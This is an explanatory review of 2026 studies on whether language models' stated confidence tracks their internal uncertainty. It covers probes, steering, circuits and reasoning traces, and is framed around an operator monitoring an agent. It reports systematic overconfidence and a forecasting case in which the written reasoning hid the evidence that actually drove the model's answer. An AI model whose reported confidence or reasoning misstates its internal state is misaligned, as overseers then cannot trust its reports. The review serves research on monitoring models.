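An operator who sees only a model's text could use its stated confidence in place of the internal measures if the two rose and fell together. Researchers can check this on open models by recording both for the same answer. In studies published in 2026, the two tend to move in the same direction, but the link is weak for single answers and the stated confidence is usually too high.

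### Thirty models, one answer at a time

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, each model picked an answer and rated its confidence in it from 0 to 10. The internal measure was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. Zhang and colleagues correlated ratings with probabilities across the questions of each task, then averaged the results over tasks, models and prompts. The average correlation was 0.135, a correlation at which one measure explains less than 2% of the variation in the other.

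The link looks stronger in averages. Across combinations of task, model and prompt, the mean rating and the mean probability had a correlation of 0.48. Part of that correlation comes from the difference between base models, which have only learned to continue text, and instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests. Base models generally had lower ratings and lower probabilities. Among the instruction-tuned models, the kind that people use as assistants and agents, the correlation between the means was −0.005.

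On single answers, instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher correlation than base models (0.172 against 0.118), though the difference may be due to chance. The instruction-tuned models' ratings were clearly worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 against 0.191. An operator choosing between two models by correlation alone could therefore pick the one whose ratings are further from its accuracy.

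For questions with free-form answers, Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers and compared the average confidence rating with semantic entropy, reversing the sign so that a positive correlation means agreement. On trivia questions, ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models had correlations between 0.15 and 0.59, with an average of about 0.40. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the same models averaged only 0.08. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to trivia questions having clear answers, while conversational replies depend on context. The prompts may have weakened the correlation on both tasks, because the example answers used to show the format had randomly chosen confidence scores.

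### Ratings at the ceiling

Many models give nearly the same confidence rating every time, so their ratings cannot closely follow their internal uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that most ratings fell between 80% and 100%. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to answer 524 trivia questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli had registered the hypotheses in advance, predicting that more than 60% of the ratings would be 95 or higher. The average share was 91.7%, and two of the models never gave a rating below 50.

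The ratings still separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683. To see how both results can be true, suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and rates 92 of the 100 at 95 and the other eight at 50. Even if all eight lower ratings fall on wrong answers, the AUROC is only 0.60, because most pairs of a right and a wrong answer have the same rating. An operator who paused the model at every lower rating would catch only 8 of the 40 errors. Recalibrating the ratings can't separate the other 32 from the right answers, because they all have the same rating.

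In the median model, token probabilities explained only 6% of the variation in the ratings. But when Cacioli averaged the ratings over all seven models, the average had a rank correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty. Cacioli concludes that the models hold information about particular questions, but most of it is lost when a short prompt asks for a number.

The study used one short numeric prompt, and the model always wrote its most probable answer, so other prompts might produce more varied ratings. An attempt to get more variation with ten verbal categories failed when accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models, perhaps because the prompt asked them to classify "the answer above" before they had given one.

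In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) found the same ceiling in a model that answers questions about images. Ferdous asked Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion parameters, to identify the food in 100 photographs from four options, then repeated the test after degrading the photographs in six ways, such as blur, glare and darkness, at three strengths each. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The average probability of its answer tokens was much more informative. Under strong glare, where the model got 13% of the photographs wrong, this probability had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence.

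The measured gap was even larger on the undamaged photographs, at 0.92 against 0.49, but the model was right on 99% of them, so the comparison depends on a single wrong answer. Even with the best of three prompts, a second model, SmolVLM, gave a readable number in only one of five attempts. Its token probability was also a weaker signal, and in several conditions Ferdous could not distinguish it from chance.

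Token probability also failed when the photographs were very dark. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while its stated confidence fell by 0.03 (AUROC 0.68) and its token probability by 0.06 (AUROC 0.62). A rule that paused the model at low confidence would have missed nearly all of these errors, whichever signal it used. Ferdous recommends checking the image for darkness before giving it to the model.

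Internal measures can also cluster near their maximum. In Zhang and colleagues' data, larger instruction-tuned models often gave the chosen option a probability close to 1. When stated confidence and option probability both stay near their maximum, the correlation between them is low, even if both are justifiably high. More varied ratings only partly solve this problem. In a regression across tasks, models and prompts, ratings with a wider spread correlated better with option probabilities but were further from them in value.

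### What probes add

Probes avoid one weakness of these comparisons, which is that a single token probability may itself be a poor guide to accuracy. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* makes the clearest case for probes. Its main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, read news articles, answered a question about a coming event and stated the probability that its answer was right. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 but too high above it, even though the prompt explained a scoring rule that penalizes overconfidence. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true only 70% of the time. The researchers then trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without changing the models.

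| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes have an advantage on calibration because researchers fit them to thousands of past outcomes, which adjusts them to how often the model is right. The stated probabilities get no such correction, but an operator with the same record of outcomes could correct them without access to hidden states, for example by treating a stated 0.93 as 0.70. Rescaling doesn't change the AUROC, so it is a fairer test of whether the stated number has lost information. By that test, the specialized forecaster's stated probabilities lost no information on these questions.

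The two GLM models' stated confidence does seem to leave out some internal information, since their probes ranked the forecasts better than it did by about 0.1. Some of that advantage may come from traces in which the model had already written its answer or a probability before the probe's reading. Without those traces, the advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, though the confidence interval for GLM-4.7-Flash included zero.

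The specialized forecaster's stated probabilities performed less well on unfamiliar material. Their AUROC fell to 0.587 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera. The probe remained better calibrated on these questions, but its ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.140, so it also needed recalibrating with new outcomes.

In one test from the same study, stated confidence was better calibrated than a probe. The researchers trained a version of Qwen3-8B to state calibrated confidence and tested it on competition mathematics. After recalibration, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, against 0.143 for the probe. The probe was still better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929, against 0.865 for the best signal that didn't use hidden states, the token probability of the whole response.

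### Auditing the reasoning with a probe

For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, probes at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, before the model had written any reasoning.

The researchers tested whether the written reasoning reflected the evidence behind a forecast by removing one news article at a time from the prompts of 354 questions and running the model again. In 460 cases, the stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt, so someone who read only the reasoning would not have noticed that the missing article mattered.

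The probe usually did register the change. Across these tests and 489 others in which the researchers inserted a misleading article, changes in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes in the stated probability. The two moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and 78.5% of the time in the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same.

This link is much closer than the one Zhang and colleagues found, partly because of the design. Comparing a question with an altered version of itself removes most of the differences between questions, and a probe trained on correctness measures something different from an option's probability. An operator might monitor either the stated probability or the reasoning, but while the stated probability and the hidden states both responded to the missing article, the reasoning often showed no sign of it.

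### Before and after solving a problem

An operator would prefer a warning before the agent acts, but a model may estimate its chances better after working through a problem. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked models to state their confidence after reading a factual, logical or mathematical question and again after answering it. The test included five open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose hidden states are not public. The table shows results for the commercial models and the largest open one.

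| Model | Task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Factual | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Factual | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
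| Qwen3-32B | Factual | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | Logic | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | Mathematics | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

In most rows, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after the model had attempted the question, but usually only slightly. The gain was much larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, where stated confidence was no better than guessing before the attempt and had an AUROC of 0.79 afterwards. Kale capped both right and wrong answers at 65% of each test set, so models that are normally right far more often would look more overconfident here than in ordinary use.

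In the five open models, probes did better than stated confidence both before and after the model answered. After the answer, the probes' ECE was lower by 0.17 on factual questions and 0.18 on logic, and their AUROC was higher by 0.10 and 0.15. On mathematics, ECE was lower by 0.06 and AUROC higher by 0.07. The probes also did better after the answer than before it. On factual questions, their average AUROC rose from 0.696 to 0.756.

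Kale then trained a predictor to estimate, from the hidden state before the answer, what the probe would report afterwards. It reached 0.731 on factual questions, more than halfway between the scores for the two stages. The later estimates took 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation because the model had to generate an answer first. But the predictor didn't work reliably when Kale trained it on one type of question and tested it on another. A predictor like this might flag a risky step before an agent attempts it, though Kale did not test agents.

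### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning at length before answering can also make stated confidence more reliable. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, studied DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model. When it answered first and then rated its confidence, it was regularly overconfident, while semantic entropy remained a reliable signal. Making the model write a long trace before answering made its stated scores much more reliable, even on simple factual questions. Podolak and Verma attribute this to the model exploring alternative answers in the trace, much as repeated sampling does. A separate model that read only the trace produced similar confidence scores, so the information needed to estimate confidence was available in the text.

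Reasoning can also have little effect on stated confidence. The forecasting researchers made a larger forecaster, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer without its reasoning trace. Its stated confidence hardly changed, with a rank correlation between answers with and without the trace of 0.90 on the main test set and 0.78 on a set of later news questions. Reasoning also added only 1.9 percentage points to its accuracy on the main set. The model took most of its forecast from the articles in the prompt, so reasoning may have had little to add, whereas DeepSeek R1-32B had to search its own memory.

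One of Cacioli's seven models, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, tended to give lower ratings when its trace was longer. The rank correlation was −0.41, or −0.36 after Cacioli adjusted for question difficulty. Mallappa found that trace length can predict errors about as well as token confidence or better, so a rating that falls with length could be useful even if it reflects only that length.

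### How the measurement changes the gap

All these comparisons depend on how researchers obtain each signal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* isolates this effect. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, which gave 20 settings. The researchers kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token probability.

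In one version that text was the bare question, and in the other it was the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Switching from the bare question to the original prompt raised the average token probability from 0.149 to 0.732 and its AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. The AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.702 because the stated confidence was the same in both versions. A researcher using the bare question would usually conclude that stated confidence ranks answers better than token probability does, while one using the original prompt would usually conclude the opposite. The better signal clearly switched in 8 of the 20 settings by AUROC, and in 8 by ECE.

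Most of the change appeared as soon as the prompt asked for a short guess, even without a request for confidence. This is plausibly because a chat model would normally answer a bare question in a full sentence, which makes the short answer an unlikely string. Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this difficulty. When the models answered with a letter, the AUROC gap moved by only 0.043 on average, and the same signal always remained the better one. The prompt is therefore less likely to explain the weak correlations that Zhang and colleagues found on tasks with fixed options.

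For an agent, the relevant probability is the one under the prompt that produced the action. Measured that way, the internal signal does better on these questions, though by a modest 0.055 in AUROC. An operator also cannot set a threshold under one prompt and use it under another, because a limit of 0.7 would stop most answers in the first version of this test and let most through in the second.

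Repeated sampling has a similar weakness. In the forecasting study, raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, reduced the share of forecasts that agreed with the most common one from 66% to 30%. Accuracy held steady near 37% for most of the temperature range, and stated confidence stayed near 50% throughout. Stated confidence did not follow the internal measure here, but the internal measure had changed without any change in what the model knew.

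Stated confidence also changes with irrelevant features of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues put short remarks before the questions they asked three models. Praise raised the average confidence rating from 8.4 to 8.8 out of 10 and cut its correlation with option probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism also raised the ratings, and so did irrelevant remarks, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. Telling the models to report the softmax probabilities of their final layer made no significant difference.

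The wording of an answer also affects how much confidence a model states in it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, models rated ready-made answers. Changing a correct trivia answer from another accepted form to the standard one raised stated confidence by 0.114, while replacing another model's plausible wrong answer with the correct one raised it by only 0.056. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. If an operator asks a second model to rate the agent's plan, the rating may therefore depend more on how the plan is phrased than on whether it is right.

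### What varies with the model and the task

Across these models and tasks, stated confidence is usually higher than accuracy, and it usually leaves out some information that researchers can recover from inside the model. The amount left out varies widely and is not always smaller in larger or newer models.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, the link between ratings and option probabilities tended to strengthen with model size among base models but stayed flat or weakened among instruction-tuned models. It was weaker in Qwen3 than in the older Qwen2.5 (0.218 against 0.340), and the ratings of the 14-billion-parameter base model also varied less. Kale found a clearer benefit from size, at least for predicting correctness. Stated confidence after answering mathematics questions had an AUROC of 0.53 for Qwen3-7B and 0.69 for Qwen3-32B. Outside researchers can compare the stated confidence of the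 most capable commercial models only with accuracy, so it is unknown whether their confidence follows their internal state more closely.

The link also tended to be stronger on easier tasks, though the size of that effect was uncertain. The exception was a task in which models had to find the humorous misspelling of a band or film name. Accuracy was low, but ratings and option probabilities agreed unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may have followed how familiar the spelling looked. If so, they agreed because both reflected the same mistake, and an operator who took their agreement as confirmation would have been misled.

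Weak confidence ratings can still be useful when combined across many answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, answer each question 16 times and rate every answer. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and a vote weighted by the ratings was right 78.3% of the time. Weighting by ratings with only three verbal levels gave 75.3%, so the finer scale behind the 78.3% result seems to have carried more information. This was a small test of one model, and the gain came from pooling 16 answers, whereas an operator deciding whether to allow one deletion usually has a single rating.

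## How a model produces a stated confidence

A model might produce a confidence rating only because the prompt asks for one, or it might report an assessment it had already made while answering. The difference matters to an operator who has only one rating to go on. Comparing ratings with probabilities can't show which happened, so researchers change the model's hidden states while it is running and check whether the rating changes too.

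### Computed on request or stored in advance

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests two hypotheses about when a model computes the confidence it states. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes its confidence from the question and answer only when prompted for it. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model computes its confidence while answering, stores the result in hidden states near the answer, and retrieves it when prompted for a rating.

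The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, ran the main experiments on Gemma 3 27B, the company's open 62-layer model. The model first answered trivia questions. A second prompt showed it each question and the answer it had given, followed by a line break and a list of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model wrote its rating next.

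The order of the prompt matters because a hidden state depends only on the current token and the ones before it. At the line break after the answer, the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If the model stores its confidence before being asked for it, this line break is a natural place to look. However, the prompt began with a statement that the model would see an answer it had given earlier, which may have hinted at an evaluation.

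Kumaran and colleagues interfered with the model in five ways:

- **Steering.** They subtracted the average hidden state of 25 answers with the lowest ratings from that of 25 answers with the highest, then added or subtracted a multiple of the difference at one position and one layer.
- **Patching.** They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which pushed confidence down to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at a single position.
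- **Noising.** They left the answer alone and replaced the hidden state at a single position with an average over many questions.
- **Swapping.** They copied the hidden state at one position from one question to another question with a different rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings showed how much disruption any swap causes.
- **Blocking attention.** They stopped the model from drawing on chosen earlier tokens at chosen positions.

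| Experiment | Expected if computed on request | Expected if stored in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at the line break | No change in the rating | Rating rises or falls with the steering | Rose and fell, most at layers 21–25 |
| Patching the line break | Little or no recovery | At least partial recovery | 24% of the lost confidence recovered at layer 25 |
| Noising the line break | No disruption | Disruption | Partial disruption, most at layer 25 |
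| Swapping the line break's state | Disruption unrelated to the other question's rating | Rating moves toward the other question's | Moved toward it, most at layer 26 |
| Blocking the final colon from the question and answer | Rating changes often | Rating rarely changes | Changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control |

All five results favor storage. The swaps rule out an objection to the first three experiments, that the line break might only hold a description of the answer. After a swap, the prompt still contained the original question and answer, yet the rating moved toward the other question's rating. The same interventions one token after the line break had almost no effect, so the results depend on where the model is disturbed.

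### The path to the rating

Steering the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, which are later than the best layers for steering the line break. This is consistent with the line break collecting information from the answer tokens and the colon then retrieving it. To test these links directly, Kumaran and colleagues used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Cutting the line break off from the answer changed the rating in about 20% of cases, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28. Cutting the colon off from the line break changed it in about 21%, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36.

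With the original, longer prompt, cutting the link between the colon and the line break had no effect, probably because the more than one hundred tokens between them can pass the information along. When the researchers stopped every later token from drawing on the line break, the rating changed in 20% of cases.

Some information also bypasses the line break. Half of the ratings changed when no later token could draw on the last token of the answer, and 20% still changed when only the line break could. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe retrieval from storage as the dominant route, but not necessarily the only one.

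The main pattern also appeared with numerical ratings, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping at the line break still affected the rating, but noising did not. Information about confidence built up over the reasoning trace and was strongest at its last token, so the model could apparently retrieve it from there when the line break was noised. If an agent reasons at length, there may therefore be no single position where an operator could read or remove all of its stored confidence.

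### More than a token probability

The stored information appears to include more than the probability of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues measured how much of the variation in confidence ratings different signals could explain. The average log-probability of the answer tokens explained 8.4%. Six summaries of the token probabilities, including the minimum and the variance, together explained 10.0%. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%.

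In another test, steering, patching and noising at the token just before the answer had no effect on the rating, even though that token's final hidden state determines the probabilities for the answer's first token. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, using more than the signals that produced the answer. This would help explain why Zhang and colleagues found such a weak link between ratings and option probabilities.

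But a signal that uses more information isn't necessarily more accurate. On these questions, the ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's average log-probability. The remaining variation in the ratings could come from anything the model associates with good answers, whether or not it makes an answer more likely to be right.

The researchers built their steering direction by comparing high and low confidence ratings on only the questions that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy was the same in both groups. The direction still controlled the rating, so part of what the model stores as confidence can vary while correctness stays fixed.

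### One direction for how sure an answer sounds

A model can also express doubt in an ordinary sentence instead of a rating. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for the internal source of this doubt. They had another language model score how uncertain each answer sounded, from a flat assertion to "I don't know". They then took the average hidden state at the end of questions that received doubtful answers and subtracted the average for questions that received confident ones.

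Adding the resulting direction to the hidden states made answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound surer. This worked in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, though Qwen was less sensitive. Directions from three sets of trivia questions were similar from the middle layers onward, and a direction from one set could control how doubtful answers to the others sounded. Ji and colleagues conclude that a single direction governs how sure an answer sounds, but the experiments don't rule out other internal influences.

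Expressed doubt correlated only moderately with semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among sampled answers. Ji and colleagues divided both signals into high and low and counted how often one was high while the other was low. In the three smaller models, this happened on 36% to 42% of questions.

Not all of these mismatches are faults. A model that always replies "I don't know" expresses a lot of doubt but has low semantic entropy, because its replies all mean the same thing. Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 43% of the time on PopQA, a set of questions often about obscure subjects, which probably contributed to its correlation of only 0.05 there.

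The more dangerous mismatch is a confident answer when repeated samples disagree. To correct it, Ji and colleagues added the doubt direction whenever semantic entropy was higher than the expressed doubt, and set its strength according to the gap between the two. The table shows averages over the three sets of questions, before and after steering.

| Model | Correlation with semantic entropy | Mismatches | Wrong answers that sounded confident | Refusals | Correct answers |
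|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 → 0.55 | 36% → 28% | 32% → 22% | 19% → 28% | 49% → 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 → 0.60 | 42% → 22% | 47% → 29% | 8% → 21% | 45% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 → 0.39 | 40% → 33% | 48% → 35% | 16% → 22% | 36% → 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.60 → 0.76 | 17% → 12% | 30% → 24% | 6% → 10% | 64% → 63% |

Steering reduced confident wrong answers by about 30% in relative terms across the smaller models. It did not give the models any new knowledge, so most of this reduction came from refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 percentage points. Of this drop, 6.7 points came from the model no longer giving a wrong answer, and 3.4 points came from it giving a wrong answer with less stated confidence. Steering also reduced correct answers by 2.1 points.

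Some of the reduction was also unrelated to doubt. When Ji and colleagues replaced the direction with random vectors, confident errors by Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA still fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, most of the way to the 19.0% reached with the real direction. The real direction had a much larger advantage on NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches, where it lowered the rate from 40.2% to 26.2% and random vectors lowered it to 35.2%.

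The mismatch also helps detect errors. A classifier that combined expressed doubt with semantic entropy detected wrong answers better than semantic entropy alone in all nine pairings of the smaller models and question sets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.712 to 0.757 on PopQA but only from 0.792 to 0.797 on TriviaQA.

### The geometry of confidence and accuracy

Semantic entropy is only an estimate, so *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* compared stated confidence with accuracy instead. One linear probe was trained to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence the model would state. Both quantities could be read from the hidden states, but the probes used nearly orthogonal directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

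A hidden state with only two numbers, $h = (x, y)$, shows why this matters. Suppose stated confidence depends only on $x$, so its direction is $c = (1, 0)$, and expected accuracy depends only on $y$, so its direction is $a = (0, 1)$. The cosine similarity of the two directions is

$$\cos(c, a) = \frac{c \cdot a}{\lVert c \rVert\,\lVert a \rVert} = 0$$

It would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction and −1 if they pointed in opposite directions. The model states a confidence of 0.9 both for a question with $h = (0.9, 0.8)$, which it usually gets right, and for one with $h = (0.9, 0.2)$, which it usually gets wrong. An accuracy probe can tell the two questions apart by reading $y$. Steering the model by −0.7 along $c$ on the second question lowers its stated confidence to 0.2 without changing $y$.

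Confidence and accuracy can still be related when their directions are orthogonal. For example, if the questions had hidden states of $(0.2, 0.2)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.8, 0.8)$, stated confidence would match accuracy perfectly. Also, in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions chosen at random are nearly orthogonal.

In further tests, the researchers removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. The most closely related combinations of the two sets of directions had a correlation of at most 0.40. The signals for accuracy and stated confidence therefore seem weakly related rather than completely separate.

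The relationship also depended on the prompt. Here the researchers compared directions based on average hidden states, much as Ji and colleagues had. When a prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the directions for confidence and accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it asked for a rating and a solution together, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. In the two-dimensional example, a similarity of −0.63 would tilt the confidence direction to about $(0.78, -0.63)$, so raising $y$ by 0.5 would lower stated confidence by about 0.3. The model would tend to sound less sure on questions it was more likely to get right.

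The researchers call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect", but their experiment doesn't show that reasoning before a rating makes the rating worse. The combined prompt asked for the rating first and the solution second, and the researchers used hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result therefore shows that asking for both tasks at once changes the geometry. When Podolak and Verma tested DeepSeek R1-32B, they found that reasoning before a rating made the rating better.

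### Correcting the rating in two stages

If a model's hidden states contain a better estimate of its chance of answering correctly than the one it states, steering can bring its stated confidence closer to that estimate. First, a probe uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict this chance. Then, in a separate run, the researchers ask the model for a confidence rating and steer it until its average stated confidence matches the prediction.

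To choose the steering strength, the researchers first measure how different strengths change the model's stated confidence. Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 45% on mathematics problems without steering, 55% at a strength of 0.25 and 29% at −0.5. So if the probe predicts a 55% chance of success, they apply a strength of about 0.25. The model solves the problem in a separate run, so steering its confidence doesn't affect the solution.

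On competition mathematics, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. These are large improvements, but the useful information comes from the probe, and an operator with access to the hidden states could read the probe's estimate directly. Steering is more useful to a company that wants to give better confidence ratings to people who see only the text.

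It is also unclear what the steering direction represents. The researchers built it by asking the same questions with eleven different instructions about confidence, one of which told the model to assume it was probably wrong. The direction may partly reflect how the model follows such instructions rather than how it normally arrives at a rating. But it also worked on other kinds of questions, and directions from base models changed the stated confidence of their instruction-tuned versions.

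### Circuits that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make its ratings too high. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A circuit is a set of such components, with the connections between them, that produces a particular behavior. (Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, search for attention heads behind overconfident token probabilities, which is a different problem.)

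Zhao and colleagues studied two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took questions that the models had answered wrongly, replaced the answer with the right one, and measured how much the gap between the logits for high and low confidence ratings changed. For cases where the replacement sharply reduced the model's preference for high ratings, they traced which connections were responsible. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference on two sets of trivia questions. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions.

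This circuit seems to raise confidence in whatever answer the model originally gave. A further test showed that it does not detect whether the answer is true. When Qwen2.5-3B had wrongly given a man's occupation as "architect", the researchers replaced that answer with the correct "politician", the incorrect "priest" and the nonsensical "board game". Across many such questions, the right answer lowered the logit gap by 8.50, another plausible wrong answer by 7.71 and an unrelated phrase by 8.68.

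This can't be true of every component that affects a rating, because Zhao and colleagues had selected cases in which the right answer lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, the ten most important components were all different from the ten in the selected cases. These other components might respond to the truth of an answer, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with plausible wrong answers in those cases.

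Steering the ten most important components reduced the ECE on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama-3.2-3B. For Llama, slightly weaker steering gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 instead of 0.161). Accuracy was the same at both settings, so the stronger steering probably made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

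An operator who only wants better-calibrated ratings doesn't need to change the circuit. Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from ratings to past outcomes, gave a lower ECE in all four combinations of model and question set that Zhao and colleagues compared. The circuit is more useful for explaining why the ratings are too high.

### How a stored self-evaluation can still be wrong

Kumaran and colleagues describe a sophisticated self-evaluation, while the other two 2026 studies describe ratings that have little to do with accuracy. These findings are compatible because a model can evaluate its answer before anyone asks it to, and use more than token probabilities to do so, while still giving too much weight to things that don't make an answer right.

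Suppose the agent on the server decides that the old backup folder holds only duplicates. Its stored confidence could rise because duplicates are plausible in a backup folder and because the answer is its own, although neither fact shows what is in this particular folder. If so, the agent's confidence rating would reflect a real internal assessment, but deleting the folder could still be a mistake.

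The circuit that Zhao and colleagues found may add a second source of error. It acts mostly in the later layers, at the position where the model is about to write its rating. A stored evaluation could contain some information about accuracy, and later components could then push almost every rating upward. This would fit the common pattern in which ratings cluster near the maximum but still rank answers slightly better than chance. No study discussed here has traced both processes in one model, and the largest model in which Zhao and colleagues found their circuit has 7 billion parameters, compared with Gemma's 27 billion.

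The studies also collected confidence ratings at different times. Kumaran and colleagues had the model rate an answer it had already given, while *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* had the model estimate its chances before answering. Kale found that ratings given after an attempt usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than ratings given before, so asking beforehand may partly explain the weak link between confidence and accuracy.

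An operator could also read the stored state with a probe. A probe trained to predict the model's rating would reproduce the rating's overconfidence, but one trained on whether past answers were right could use information about accuracy that the rating leaves out.

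## What "wait" and "maybe" in a reasoning trace show about internal confidence

A reasoning model often writes words of doubt before anyone asks it to rate its confidence. While deciding about the backup folder, the agent might write "maybe these are duplicates" and then "wait, let me check the dates". An operator could have software count such phrases and pause the agent when it writes many of them. That would only work if the model writes them more often when it is less sure. Studies from 2026 suggest that it does, but also that models pick up much of their hesitation from training.

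### Scoring each step of a trace

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, from researchers at Yale University, compares expressed confidence with internal confidence at every step of a reasoning trace. The researchers split traces into steps at blank lines, and a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored each step's decisiveness $D$, or how sure it sounded, from 0 to 1. They estimated internal confidence $C$ in one of three ways: the DeepConf token-probability score, Mao and Venkat's recurrent score, or repeated sampling. For sampling, they cut the trace off before a step, had the reasoning model continue it ten times, and counted the continuations that were consistent with the original step. The faithfulness of a step is $F = 1 - |D - C|$, the measure that Yona, Aharoni and Geva applied to single claims. The faithfulness of a trace is the average over its steps.

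Suppose a trace has two steps. The first sounds unsure ($D = 0.3$) although the model is confident ($C = 0.8$), and the second sounds sure ($D = 0.9$) although the model is less confident ($C = 0.4$). Both gaps are 0.5, so the trace scores 0.5. If the researchers had averaged decisiveness and confidence across the steps first, both would have been 0.6 and the trace would have received a perfect score of 0.

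To score a whole dataset, they sorted the traces by confidence, divided them into equal-sized groups, and weighted each group by the range of confidence it covered. This stops a large cluster of traces with similar confidence from dominating the score.

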